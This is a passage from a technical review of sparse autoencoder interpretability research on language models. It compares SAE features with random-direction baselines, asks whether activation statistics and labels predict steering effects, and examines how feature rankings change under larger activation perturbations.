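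Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the end-to-end features had the least effect on the output, even though their training takes the output into account. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these directions are more isotropic than those of a standard SAE. If so, an end-to-end SAE may preserve the output partly by putting its reconstruction errors in directions that don't affect the output, which would help reconstruction but wouldn't produce influential features.

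The effect of L0 may have a similar explanation, since Lee and Heimersheim note that features from a low-L0 SAE may align better with the top principal components. Neither baseline rules this out, because a covariance-matched direction still has part of its length outside those components. A better test would compare each feature with random directions that have the same share of their length in each principal component. All of these comparisons also rely on averages over many tokens, and the advantage of the new baselines over isotropic directions was less clear in the individual curves that Lee and Heimersheim examined.

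### Single features against mixtures

Heimersheim and Mendel predicted in *Interim research report* that a push along one SAE direction would affect the model sooner than a push spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested a version of this prediction in Gemma-2-9B in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the model had changed by a set amount. Rotation slightly shrinks the component along the original activation, but by the same amount for every direction at a given angle, so the comparison is fair.

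They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions. Suppose that the push needs a length of $r_1$ along the first direction alone, or $r_2$ along the second alone, to reach the threshold. (For a rotation, the length is proportional to the sine of the angle.) If a mixed push moves $s_1$ along one and $s_2$ along the other, their model says that it reaches the threshold when

$$\left(\frac{s_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

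The exponent $p$ measures how much more sensitive the output is to the single directions than to their mixtures. If the output is equally sensitive to both directions and $p$ is 2, an even mixture needs the same length as either direction alone. If $p$ is above 2, the mixture must be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as long. As $p$ grows very large, only the larger component counts, and the mixture must be 41% longer.

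The table shows the average exponent for each type of direction and the extra distance the formula implies. A *contrastive* direction is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The optimised directions are vectors that the experimenters adjusted to have a large effect on later activations. Each random difference is the average of 30 differences between unrelated real activations, so it is built like a contrastive direction but without the concept.

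| Type of direction | Mean exponent $p$ | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 4.3% |
| Optimised | 2.21 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The 95% confidence interval is 2.14 to 2.47 for SAE features and 2.00 to 2.10 for random differences, so the SAE directions seem to differ even from this strict baseline. But the difference is small in practice. A push spread evenly over two SAE features has to go only about 4% farther than a push along one. Slight cancellation between the two features' effects could produce a gap of that size, even if neither feature had a special role in the model.

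The low exponent may also be due to imperfect SAE features. In a small artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 along the true features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. The SAE directions in Gemma could be rough approximations of directions with higher exponents. But a high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a real feature. When the researchers searched for directions that maximise the exponent, their preliminary results included some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

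We also can't use the exponent to determine whether SAE directions are more influential than random ones, because the formula divides each component by the length its own direction needs. Two SAE features could have an exponent of 2.28 even if each needs a longer push than a typical random direction. These individual differences can be much larger than 4%. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions in the study were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive.

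Earlier preliminary experiments compared individual directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. Contrastive directions, such as English to Mandarin or Python to Haskell, changed later activations at much smaller angles than differences between randomly chosen real activations did. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random differences, whether their features were the most active on the prompt, responded to the opposite concept, or were picked at random from the dictionary.

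These results cover only three concepts, with ten test prompts each and pushes at early layers. The prompts may also have favoured the contrastive directions, because the experiments pushed English text towards Mandarin, for example, which gave the push a natural destination. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim started from unrelated web text and found a less uniform advantage. Their contrastive directions for wealth and gender had more effect than isotropic directions on most prompts, but at some angles this held for as few as 63% of them.

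### Random features from the same dictionary

SAE features as a group can change the output more than random isotropic directions, even if a particular feature changes it no more than its neighbours do. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated these two comparisons in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes that contained names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, and looked for SAE features that could stop the models from revealing this information. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information, they selected the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the private text.

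The intervention subtracted twice the feature's contribution, reversing its sign. The controls were changes of the same length at the same tokens, either in random isotropic directions or along other decoder directions from the same SAE. In 17 of the 36 combinations, suppressing the feature reduced the average log-probability of the private text by at least 0.3. Only one combination passed a stricter test, which also required the private tokens to rank lower among the model's predictions and both effects to be at least five times as large as for isotropic directions.

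Three cases, all for names, show how the choice of control can change the verdict:

| Model and layer | Selected feature against isotropic directions | Random features from the same SAE that matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | About 2,000 times the effect | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | Larger effect | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 0.37 times the effect | 20 of 20 |

The feature at layer 16 of Llama is good evidence that an SAE can contain a direction with an unusually strong and specific effect. Suppressing it also changed the model's accuracy by at most one percentage point on two sets of medical questions and one of general knowledge. At layer 8, the selected feature has a larger effect than isotropic directions, but most of the other SAE features have a larger effect still. An experimenter who used only the isotropic baseline would have wrongly concluded that this feature's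 effect was unusual.

In the Gemma case, the pushes probably disrupted the model in general, since accuracy on the question sets fell by 12 to 34 points there and in a similar Qwen case. The same-dictionary control may also be harsher than it looks, because it pushes backwards along features that are usually off, and real activations would rarely contain a negative amount of a feature. The study tests effects on the probability of particular strings, so a feature that fails the test could still have a large effect on the rest of the output distribution.

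### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test an SAE is to make part of it random and see whether it performs worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of restricted SAE. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions, and training adjusts only how strongly each one activates. A *soft-frozen decoder* can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine when each feature activates stay random, while the decoder learns.

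One of their tests was causal editing. The experimenter takes the SAE features of one city's name, such as "Paris", and replaces some of them with their values for another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French. The score is the average of two parts, success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone. These are the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

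| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The paper's headline comparison, 0.73 against 0.72, is between the soft-frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE. But a soft-frozen direction is not very random. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting point leaves room for a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it:

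$$d = 0.8\,d_{\text{start}} + 0.6\,d_{\text{learned}}.$$

In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two isotropic directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore align a soft-frozen direction with a useful one far better than chance. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which allows a learned component of up to 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68.

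The strictly frozen decoders are the better test of random directions, and they did clearly worse than the trained SAE. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the chosen fact but leave all the others alone. Measured from that baseline, the trained SAE gains 0.22 and the frozen decoders gain only about 0.06. At the other Gemma layer tested, and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can learn little about editing from those comparisons. Across all the models, layers and restrictions, the trained SAE was significantly better at causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons.

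A combination of random directions can approximate a useful edit even if no single direction in it is meaningful on its own, because there are many directions to choose from and training selects among them. The dictionary has 73,728 directions, 32 for every dimension, and the encoder learns which ones to combine for each activation. The editing test then trains a mask that chooses which features to swap. A good editing score is therefore weak evidence that the individual directions are special. A good score from a partly random SAE also doesn't show that random directions are individually as influential as trained ones, because the test never pushes along one direction at a time.

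Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes an additional test, in which researchers train several SAEs from different random starts and check which features reappear. In that paper's experiments, features from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still score well on automatic labelling, but they didn't reappear from one SAE to the next.

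An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. Olmo and colleagues describe a related bias in language models, where standard SAEs tend to miss features that have small activations but strongly influence the output. A ranking of only SAE features could therefore leave out some of the most influential directions.

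The average SAE feature may be the wrong thing to compare with a random direction, because steering a model requires only a few good features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) supports this view by showing that selecting features by their effect on the output improved steering by a factor of two to three on a benchmark where SAEs had done poorly. How well the same dictionary performs can therefore depend on how the experimenter selects features from it.

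## Do feature labels and activation statistics pick out the influential directions?

The usual ways of choosing features from an SAE can miss influential directions it contains. In most of them, an experimenter runs the model on many texts, records when each feature is active, and picks the features whose activations best predict an answer or match a concept. Labels also come from these records. But measuring a feature's influence requires changing its activation or computing what a change would do.

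Activation statistics are poor predictors of how much a feature will change an answer. Written labels are also unreliable, although some carefully matched labels describe what happens when we push activations along the feature's direction.

### Predicting interventions from observed activations

The most thorough comparison is *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026). They tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model, on eleven tasks, including naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They measured the output by the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task.

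For each feature, they compared two predictions of what an intervention would do. One is the *attribution*, which multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the output and averages over prompts:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes to it, and $F$ is the output. The other prediction comes from a linear probe, which fits a straight line relating the output to how much of the feature's decoder direction the final token's activation contains. Its slope is the *probe coefficient* $\beta$. If the line also described interventions, moving the activation one unit along the direction would change the output by $\beta$. Each line was fitted to prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, so that it wouldn't mainly reflect differences between answers.

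One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked 39 features with FDFI, a statistical importance score designed to account for dependence between features. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403 despite moving the activation only a quarter as far. Attribution predicted both changes closely. This example only illustrates the problem, because they chose it from tasks on which attribution had done better than FDFI.

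Guo, Li and Chen also prove that observation can't settle the matter in general. Suppose the second coordinate of every recorded activation is 0. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1 + 5x_2$ then give identical outputs on all the records, but pushing one unit along the second coordinate changes the first function by 0 and the second by 5. More generally, take any vector $\zeta$ that is perpendicular to all the differences between recorded activations, and let $x_0$ be one of those activations. The function

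$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_0)$$

matches $F$ on every record, but the average effect of an intervention differs by $\zeta^\top \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)]$. If the average change in activation has any component outside the span of the recorded differences, we can choose $\zeta$ to make the effect any size and either sign.

The proof covers every score computed only from recorded activations and outputs, including correlations, probe coefficients and the first-order Sobol indices that Portone and colleagues estimate from existing samples. Gradients avoid the problem because they are computed using the model itself. The proof shows only that these scores come with no guarantee for smooth functions in general, and a trained network might behave more predictably. In the experiments, each group had at most eleven prompts, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, so nearly all of a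 typical push lay outside that span. A larger and more varied dataset would leave fewer directions unexplored.

### Why the two predictions differ

The gap between the probe's prediction $\rho$ and the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The first term, $s$, is the *Stein residual*. It compares the slope of a line fitted across prompts with the average gradient at those prompts. Suppose a feature's strength is always 0 or 1, and the output is flat near both values but rises from 0 to 1 between them. The fitted slope is 1 and the average gradient is 0. In this example, attribution gives the correct effect for small pushes, while the probe would give it for a push from 0 to 1.

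The *omitted-variable term*, $c$, arises when a feature varies together with something else that affects the output. In the simplest case, two coordinates are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1 because the first always matches the second. Changing the first coordinate alone does not change the output, so its attribution is 0. This is an extreme version of the earlier example, in which a coordinate with no effect had a first-order index of 0.81.

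The last term, $e$, is the *edit-gradient covariance*. It matters for removals, whose size varies between prompts, and is zero for a push of fixed size. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on half the prompts, where each unit of it raises the output by 1. On the other half it is off, and adding a unit would lower the output by 1. The average strength is 1 and the average gradient is 0, so multiplying the averages predicts no effect. But removing the feature lowers the output by 2 on the first half, an average of 1 across all prompts.

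In the experiments, each of the first two terms was usually at least about half as large as the probe coefficient. Better statistics on the same feature would therefore have to account for both curvature and correlated features.

### How well the predictions matched real interventions

For directions that FDFI had selected, the median attribution was only 2.8–4.6% of the probe coefficient. The ranking would be unaffected if every coefficient were too large by the same factor, but the errors weren't uniform. Among 141 feature-task pairs for which both the attribution and the coefficient differed significantly from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

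Guo, Li and Chen also removed features one at a time and checked the predictions:

| | Attribution relative to probe coefficient | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with measured effect, gradient | Correlation with measured effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
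| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign accuracy of 17–35% is below chance because a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there, even if removing the feature from earlier tokens has an effect. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly fixed this problem, but they still tended to overstate the effect, and their sign disagreed with the attribution's in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. Judging by the correlations, gradients in the two Gemma models got the signs right but predicted the sizes much less precisely.

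A direct test of the rankings compared how often each score put the feature with the strongest steering effect first. There were 28 combinations of model and task, and random choice would succeed in 3.3 of them on average. With pushes of one standard deviation, attribution succeeded in all 28, the FDFI score in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2. This test favors attribution, because a gradient is by definition the effect per unit of a very small push, and the same prompts served both to compute the attribution and to measure the effect. Attribution's lead shrinks as the pushes grow. It is more surprising that the two observational scores, FDFI and the probe coefficient, did about as well as chance.

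A harder test used different prompts for selection and evaluation. For each task, several rules chose equally large sets of up to ten features, and the researchers removed each set on held-out prompts. The table gives the extra effect of the attribution sets, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability:

| Rival selection rule | Average advantage of attribution | Combinations where attribution led | Advantage in Gemma-2-2B |
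|---|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 | 0.51 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 | 0.37 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 | 0.28 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.72 | 24 of 28 | −0.005 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 | −0.21 |

Attribution clearly beat the first three rules. Its advantage over FDFI is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the average advantage runs from −0.18 to 1.44 and the FDFI sets had the larger effect in Gemma-2-2B. Most of attribution's average advantage over every rule comes from Gemma-2-9B. The test also favours attribution in one respect, because the attribution rule chose the set with the largest sum of predicted effects, so its features tended to push the answer in the same direction. The other rules chose features by the absolute size of their scores, so some of their effects could cancel.

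These experiments support measuring or computing a feature's effects rather than observing its activations, but they don't test Sobol indices or Morris screening. Attribution is closest to Morris's signed mean $\mu$ with a tiny step. Both can miss a feature whose effects have opposite signs on different prompts. The experiments also measure one answer's log-probability instead of the whole output distribution, and none of the selection rules uses written labels.

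*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the features with the highest activation statistics is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. This may be because an SAE often splits a concept between several features, and those with lower statistics can steer about as well. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether easily computed statistics can predict how consistent a feature's effect will be and how much it will disturb other features. Across 300 features in each of four models, the best predictor differed between models, so a rule that works in one model may not work in another.

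Activation strength can be a good guide to the effect of removing a feature, as in Picozzi's test on Pythia-410M, because it determines how far the removal moves the activation. A feature's correlation with an answer across many prompts doesn't measure that distance.

### Input features and output features

Written labels can't rank features by influence because they don't indicate how much each feature affects the output. The label "the colour green" may suggest which tokens a push along that feature will affect, but it gives no reason to expect a larger KL divergence than from a push along a feature labelled "legal contracts". People use labels to choose features for a particular concept, so the relevant test is whether pushing along a feature produces the concept in its label.

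In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov separate features that mainly respond to certain tokens from features that mainly make the model produce them. For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most promotes. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they strongly amplified the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measured the rank and probability the model gave to the highest-ranked token on the list.

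Researchers gave input and output scores to 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. For example, a feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Pushing the model's activations moderately along it had no relevant effect, and pushing them strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and pushing along it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

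The output score measures only whether a push along a feature promotes the expected tokens, so a feature with a low score can still be influential. The strong push along the "primary" feature changed the text completely, so KL divergence could rank that feature highly.

Removing the roughly 60% of features with output scores below 0.01 raised the average number of listed tokens in each steered text by about 0.4, from a baseline of 0.5–0.6. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, though, because it counts the same tokens that define the output score.

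### The dispute over steering with SAEs

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. Its concepts come from existing labels of SAE features, so the SAE part of the benchmark also tests those labels. A language model scores each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

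A highly influential direction can score badly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B along a "China" feature and asked it for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave the response full marks for the concept but none for following the instruction, so its overall score was zero.

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the benchmark on two layers of the same model, with and without their output-score filter. Their results appear below beside the original ones. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights.

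| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Much of the gain over the original scores did not come from filtering. The filter raised the unfiltered rerun's score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rest of the gain. Each concept in the benchmark has its own feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filtered average therefore covers the concepts that SAEs handle best, while the other methods' scores cover the full set. The output score seems to identify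 features that steer well, but it doesn't help someone who needs one of the discarded concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead took their labels from the topic tags that users give questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each tag, they looked for features that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag. They discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though below prompting.

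When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the output score, so that their pipeline chose features and labels from activations alone, its steering scores fell only modestly. This is the best evidence that labels can predict effects. It doesn't necessarily contradict the near-chance results for activation statistics, because the tests differ. Guo, Li and Chen predicted small changes in the probability of a specific answer, while Jørgensen and Hansen steered the model strongly and checked whether a topic appeared in the text. A feature that reliably detects baseball may well make a model write about baseball without having much effect on any particular answer.

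The new labels also had advantages over those in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches from large dictionaries, and they chose a separate push strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* used one for all. User tags are also simpler than automatic labels, but that can't explain the whole result. The simpler tags made the concepts easier to produce by prompting too, yet the gap between steering and prompting on the concept score mostly closed.

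Better selection explains part of the improvement. When the researchers used the original automatic labels, the features their pipeline chose still steered better than random ones, even without the output score. The method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different family of SAEs, so its success may depend on the model or the SAEs.

### When a label and an effect come apart

Earlier researchers tested written explanations more directly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Huang and colleagues that found little causal effect even for neurons with high-confidence explanations. According to Arad and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between the quality of an SAE feature's explanation and the feature's causal role. These studies tested whether a feature's effect fits its description, but none appears to have tested whether labels predict how far the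 whole output distribution will move.

A feature's label can also match the effect of one push but not another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a clearer case in Gemma-2-2B than the Qwen disclaimer feature described earlier. The Gemma feature's label also refers to an AI's disclaimers about itself. A push of 200 against its direction reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, but it also raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. The text stayed coherent, and nothing in the label suggests the change in voice. They found no other coherent switch in style among the 50 top-ranked Qwen features. However, pushes strong enough to change Qwen's style usually damaged the text too, so it isn't clear how common such switches are.

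Labels are sometimes incomplete even as descriptions of when a feature is active. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably features activate on new texts that a language model wrote to resemble the ones that activate them. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts. Removing an inactive feature does nothing, even if its label fits the text.

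Pushing along a feature's direction can change the output even when removing the matching dictionary entry does not. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows this in a small artificial network that stores some pairs of features as opposite directions on one line. An entry in an SAE's dictionary can lie on the right line but respond only to the opposite feature. Removing the entry then has no effect when the first feature is present, while pushing along the line changes the output as expected. This happened in five pairs. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 entries that seemed to match a true feature's direction were inactive when that feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poor SAE. A small test on GPT-2 found 1 of 7. These results are little evidence about large models, but they show why a ranking based on removals can differ from one based on pushes.

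### Effects that change from one context to the next

A feature's effect on one prompt, even when measured accurately, may not predict its effect on another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues studied this problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They removed the same feature from up to 64 contexts in which it was active and recorded how every logit changed. They tested whether these changes pointed in one consistent direction, lay in a space of a few dimensions or had no simple pattern. The experiments used three types of SAE at one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

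The researchers expected consistent effects from features tied to facts, such as the country a city belongs to. Of 10,632 such features with enough data, only 25 had a single shared direction of effect. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that lay mostly in a few dimensions. The researchers also selected features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt. Only 3 of those 239 selections had a single shared direction of effect.

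These counts probably overstate the inconsistency. In each group, more than half of the features had no pattern that the method could identify, so "no single direction" often means the result was unclear. The method also weights every token equally, so scattered changes to thousands of very unlikely tokens could hide a consistent effect on the likely ones.

The features without a consistent direction can still be influential. In one task, the model had to find certain words in the prompt and give the label that earlier examples had paired with them. Removing nine features of a TopK SAE (one that keeps a fixed number of features active) reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

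Giving each feature a single rank can hide the fact that its influence depends on which output we measure. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word, and we test it on 50 prompts, each with a different word to copy. Removing the feature lowers the correct word's logit by 3 each time, so its average effect on the correct answer is −3, which would rank it highly. But if "apple" is the correct word on one prompt and its logit doesn't change on the other 49, the average effect on "apple" is only −0.06. The feature would be a good choice for disrupting copying, but a poor one for making the model say "apple".

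## Does the ranking survive larger perturbations?

A ranking made with small pushes stays the same for larger ones only if every direction's effect grows at the same rate. This is true very close to the original activation, because every direction's KL divergence grows with the square of the push there. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) confirms this growth for whole model components, though not for individual directions. As intervention strength rose from 0.01 to 0.03, the KL divergence grew with the strength to the power of 2.000 or 2.001.

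As a push grows, its effect on the output typically stays flat at first, then rises steeply, then levels off in a range where the output is often broken. Directions can reach the steep part at different push sizes, so their ranking can change. No published study appears to report how well the ranking of individual directions at one size predicts their ranking at another. The nearest evidence is Guo, Li and Chen's finding that attribution's lead over other scores shrinks as pushes grow.

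### Two directions that change places

Suppose that a push of size $\alpha$ along direction A causes a KL divergence of $0.1\alpha^2$, while a push along direction B has no effect until $\alpha$ reaches 3 and causes a divergence of $(\alpha-3)^2$ after that. At $\alpha = 4$, A has the larger effect, 1.6 compared with 1. The two effects are equal at about $\alpha = 4.4$, and by $\alpha = 6$ B has the larger effect, 9 compared with 3.6.

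Each method's result depends on which part of these curves it samples. For the Sobol rows below, the pushes along A and B are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and the stated maximum, and their effects add.

| Score | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient formula at the original activation (coefficient of $\alpha^2$) | 0.1 | 0 | A |
| Elementary effect, one step of 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | A |
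| Elementary effect, one step of 6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | B |
| Sobol index, pushes up to 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | A |
| Sobol index, pushes up to 6 | 0.16 | 0.84 | B |

The gradient formula gives B a score of zero, however strong its effect is for larger pushes. Computing gradients partway along the push would detect B's effect but could also rank B too high. At a push of size 4, B's curve has a slope of 2 and A's has a slope of 0.8, even though A's total effect is still larger.

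Morris screening depends on the step size if every step starts from the original activation. If the starting points are spread out, their range matters too. When steps of only 1 start anywhere between 0 and 5, the average elementary effect is 0.6 for A and about 1.27 for B. Sobol indices average over the whole range, so which direction ranks higher depends on the maximum push.

### Flat regions around real activations

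Heimersheim and Mendel found curves with a flat start, like B's, in GPT-2 small. They took the activation of the last token in a 10-token text, after the first layer, and rotated it in random directions while keeping its length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its length. When they started instead from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately.

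That comparison matters because a KL curve looks flat at first in any smooth network. A quantity that grows with $\alpha^2$ reaches only 1% of its final value when $\alpha$ is at 10% of its own. The straight-line distance between the original and changed activations at a late layer is a better test for a plateau, because in a linear network it would grow in proportion to $\alpha$.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used this distance on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token texts, moved the last token's activation in small increments from its value in one text to its value in the other, and recorded the change after the final layer. The curve was flat near both ends, in what they call *stable regions*, and jumped sharply in between. The jump was sharper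 in larger models and later in training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines.

Janiak and colleagues also tested pairs of similar prompts, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". In the smallest Qwen2 model, the curves for these pairs were nearly straight, which suggests that both activations lay in the same region. But each curve shows the change as a fraction of its final value, so a straight line can represent a very small change. In larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar pairs differed less.

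They saw the same pattern in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the method or the model version.

The location of the steep part depends on the direction. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, pushed 1,000 real activations towards each of several kinds of target. They recorded where the late-layer distance rose fastest:

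| Target | Average push length at the steepest point |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| SAE features matched for frequency and for their angles to the strongest feature | 21.7 |
| SAE features matched for frequency only | 24.8 |
| Random activation with realistic mean and covariance | 26.2 |

The standard deviations within each group were large, at 5 to 7. If the values are roughly normal, a push towards a random target would still reach its steepest point before a push towards a real one in about a fifth of comparisons. The frequency-matched targets were also farther away, which explains part of their delay. All these pushes also subtract the original activation, which is the problem Lee and Heimersheim identified.

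In a second experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues pushed several kinds of starting activation towards random targets. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Activations assembled from SAE features had weaker plateaus, even when the features had realistic frequencies and angles. A standard Sobol design uses artificial starting points, so it could show large effects from small changes that would barely affect the output if made to a real activation.

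The plateau also depends on the layer. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) used pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, and varied the layer where they changed GPT-2 Large's activation and the layer where they measured the result. With more layers in between, the plateaus were flatter and the jump was sharper. Early layers contributed somewhat more to this effect than late ones. So a ranking based on small pushes at an early layer may predict the effects of large pushes less reliably than one made near the output.

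### Larger models and stronger pushes

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) reports similar structure in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. It measures how fast later activations change as an activation is rotated. Two unrelated real activations usually lay in separate regions of slower change, with a barrier of rapid change between them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance typically shared one such region. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with high accuracy in all three models. The speed of change at a single activation did not, so a gradient computed only at the starting point would miss the difference.

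The distance to the barrier varies between activations. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated this by steering Llama 3.1 from English towards Chinese. They compared a single push strength, tuned on Wikipedia text, with a method that chose a separate strength for each activation so that the activation landed in the calm region on the Chinese side. On other web text, 8.2% of next tokens were in a non-Chinese script with the fixed strength, compared with 6.6% with the adaptive one. The improvement is modest, but it means that a push of one size can cross the barrier for some tokens and fall short for others. The average effect over many texts can then rise smoothly as the push grows, even if the effect on each token jumps suddenly.

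In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They added random noise to the activations of one of two sentences, at every layer, and asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. Below a certain noise level, the answers were no better than chance. Above a second, higher level, accuracy on simple comprehension questions fell below 95%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two levels were standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.010. Across the eight models, the second level was only about two to four times the first.

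If single directions behave similarly, a push only slightly larger than one with no noticeable effect may damage the model. The evidence is indirect, because the noise affected every layer and had no preferred direction. A model can also keep answering multiple-choice questions correctly while its output distribution changes slightly.

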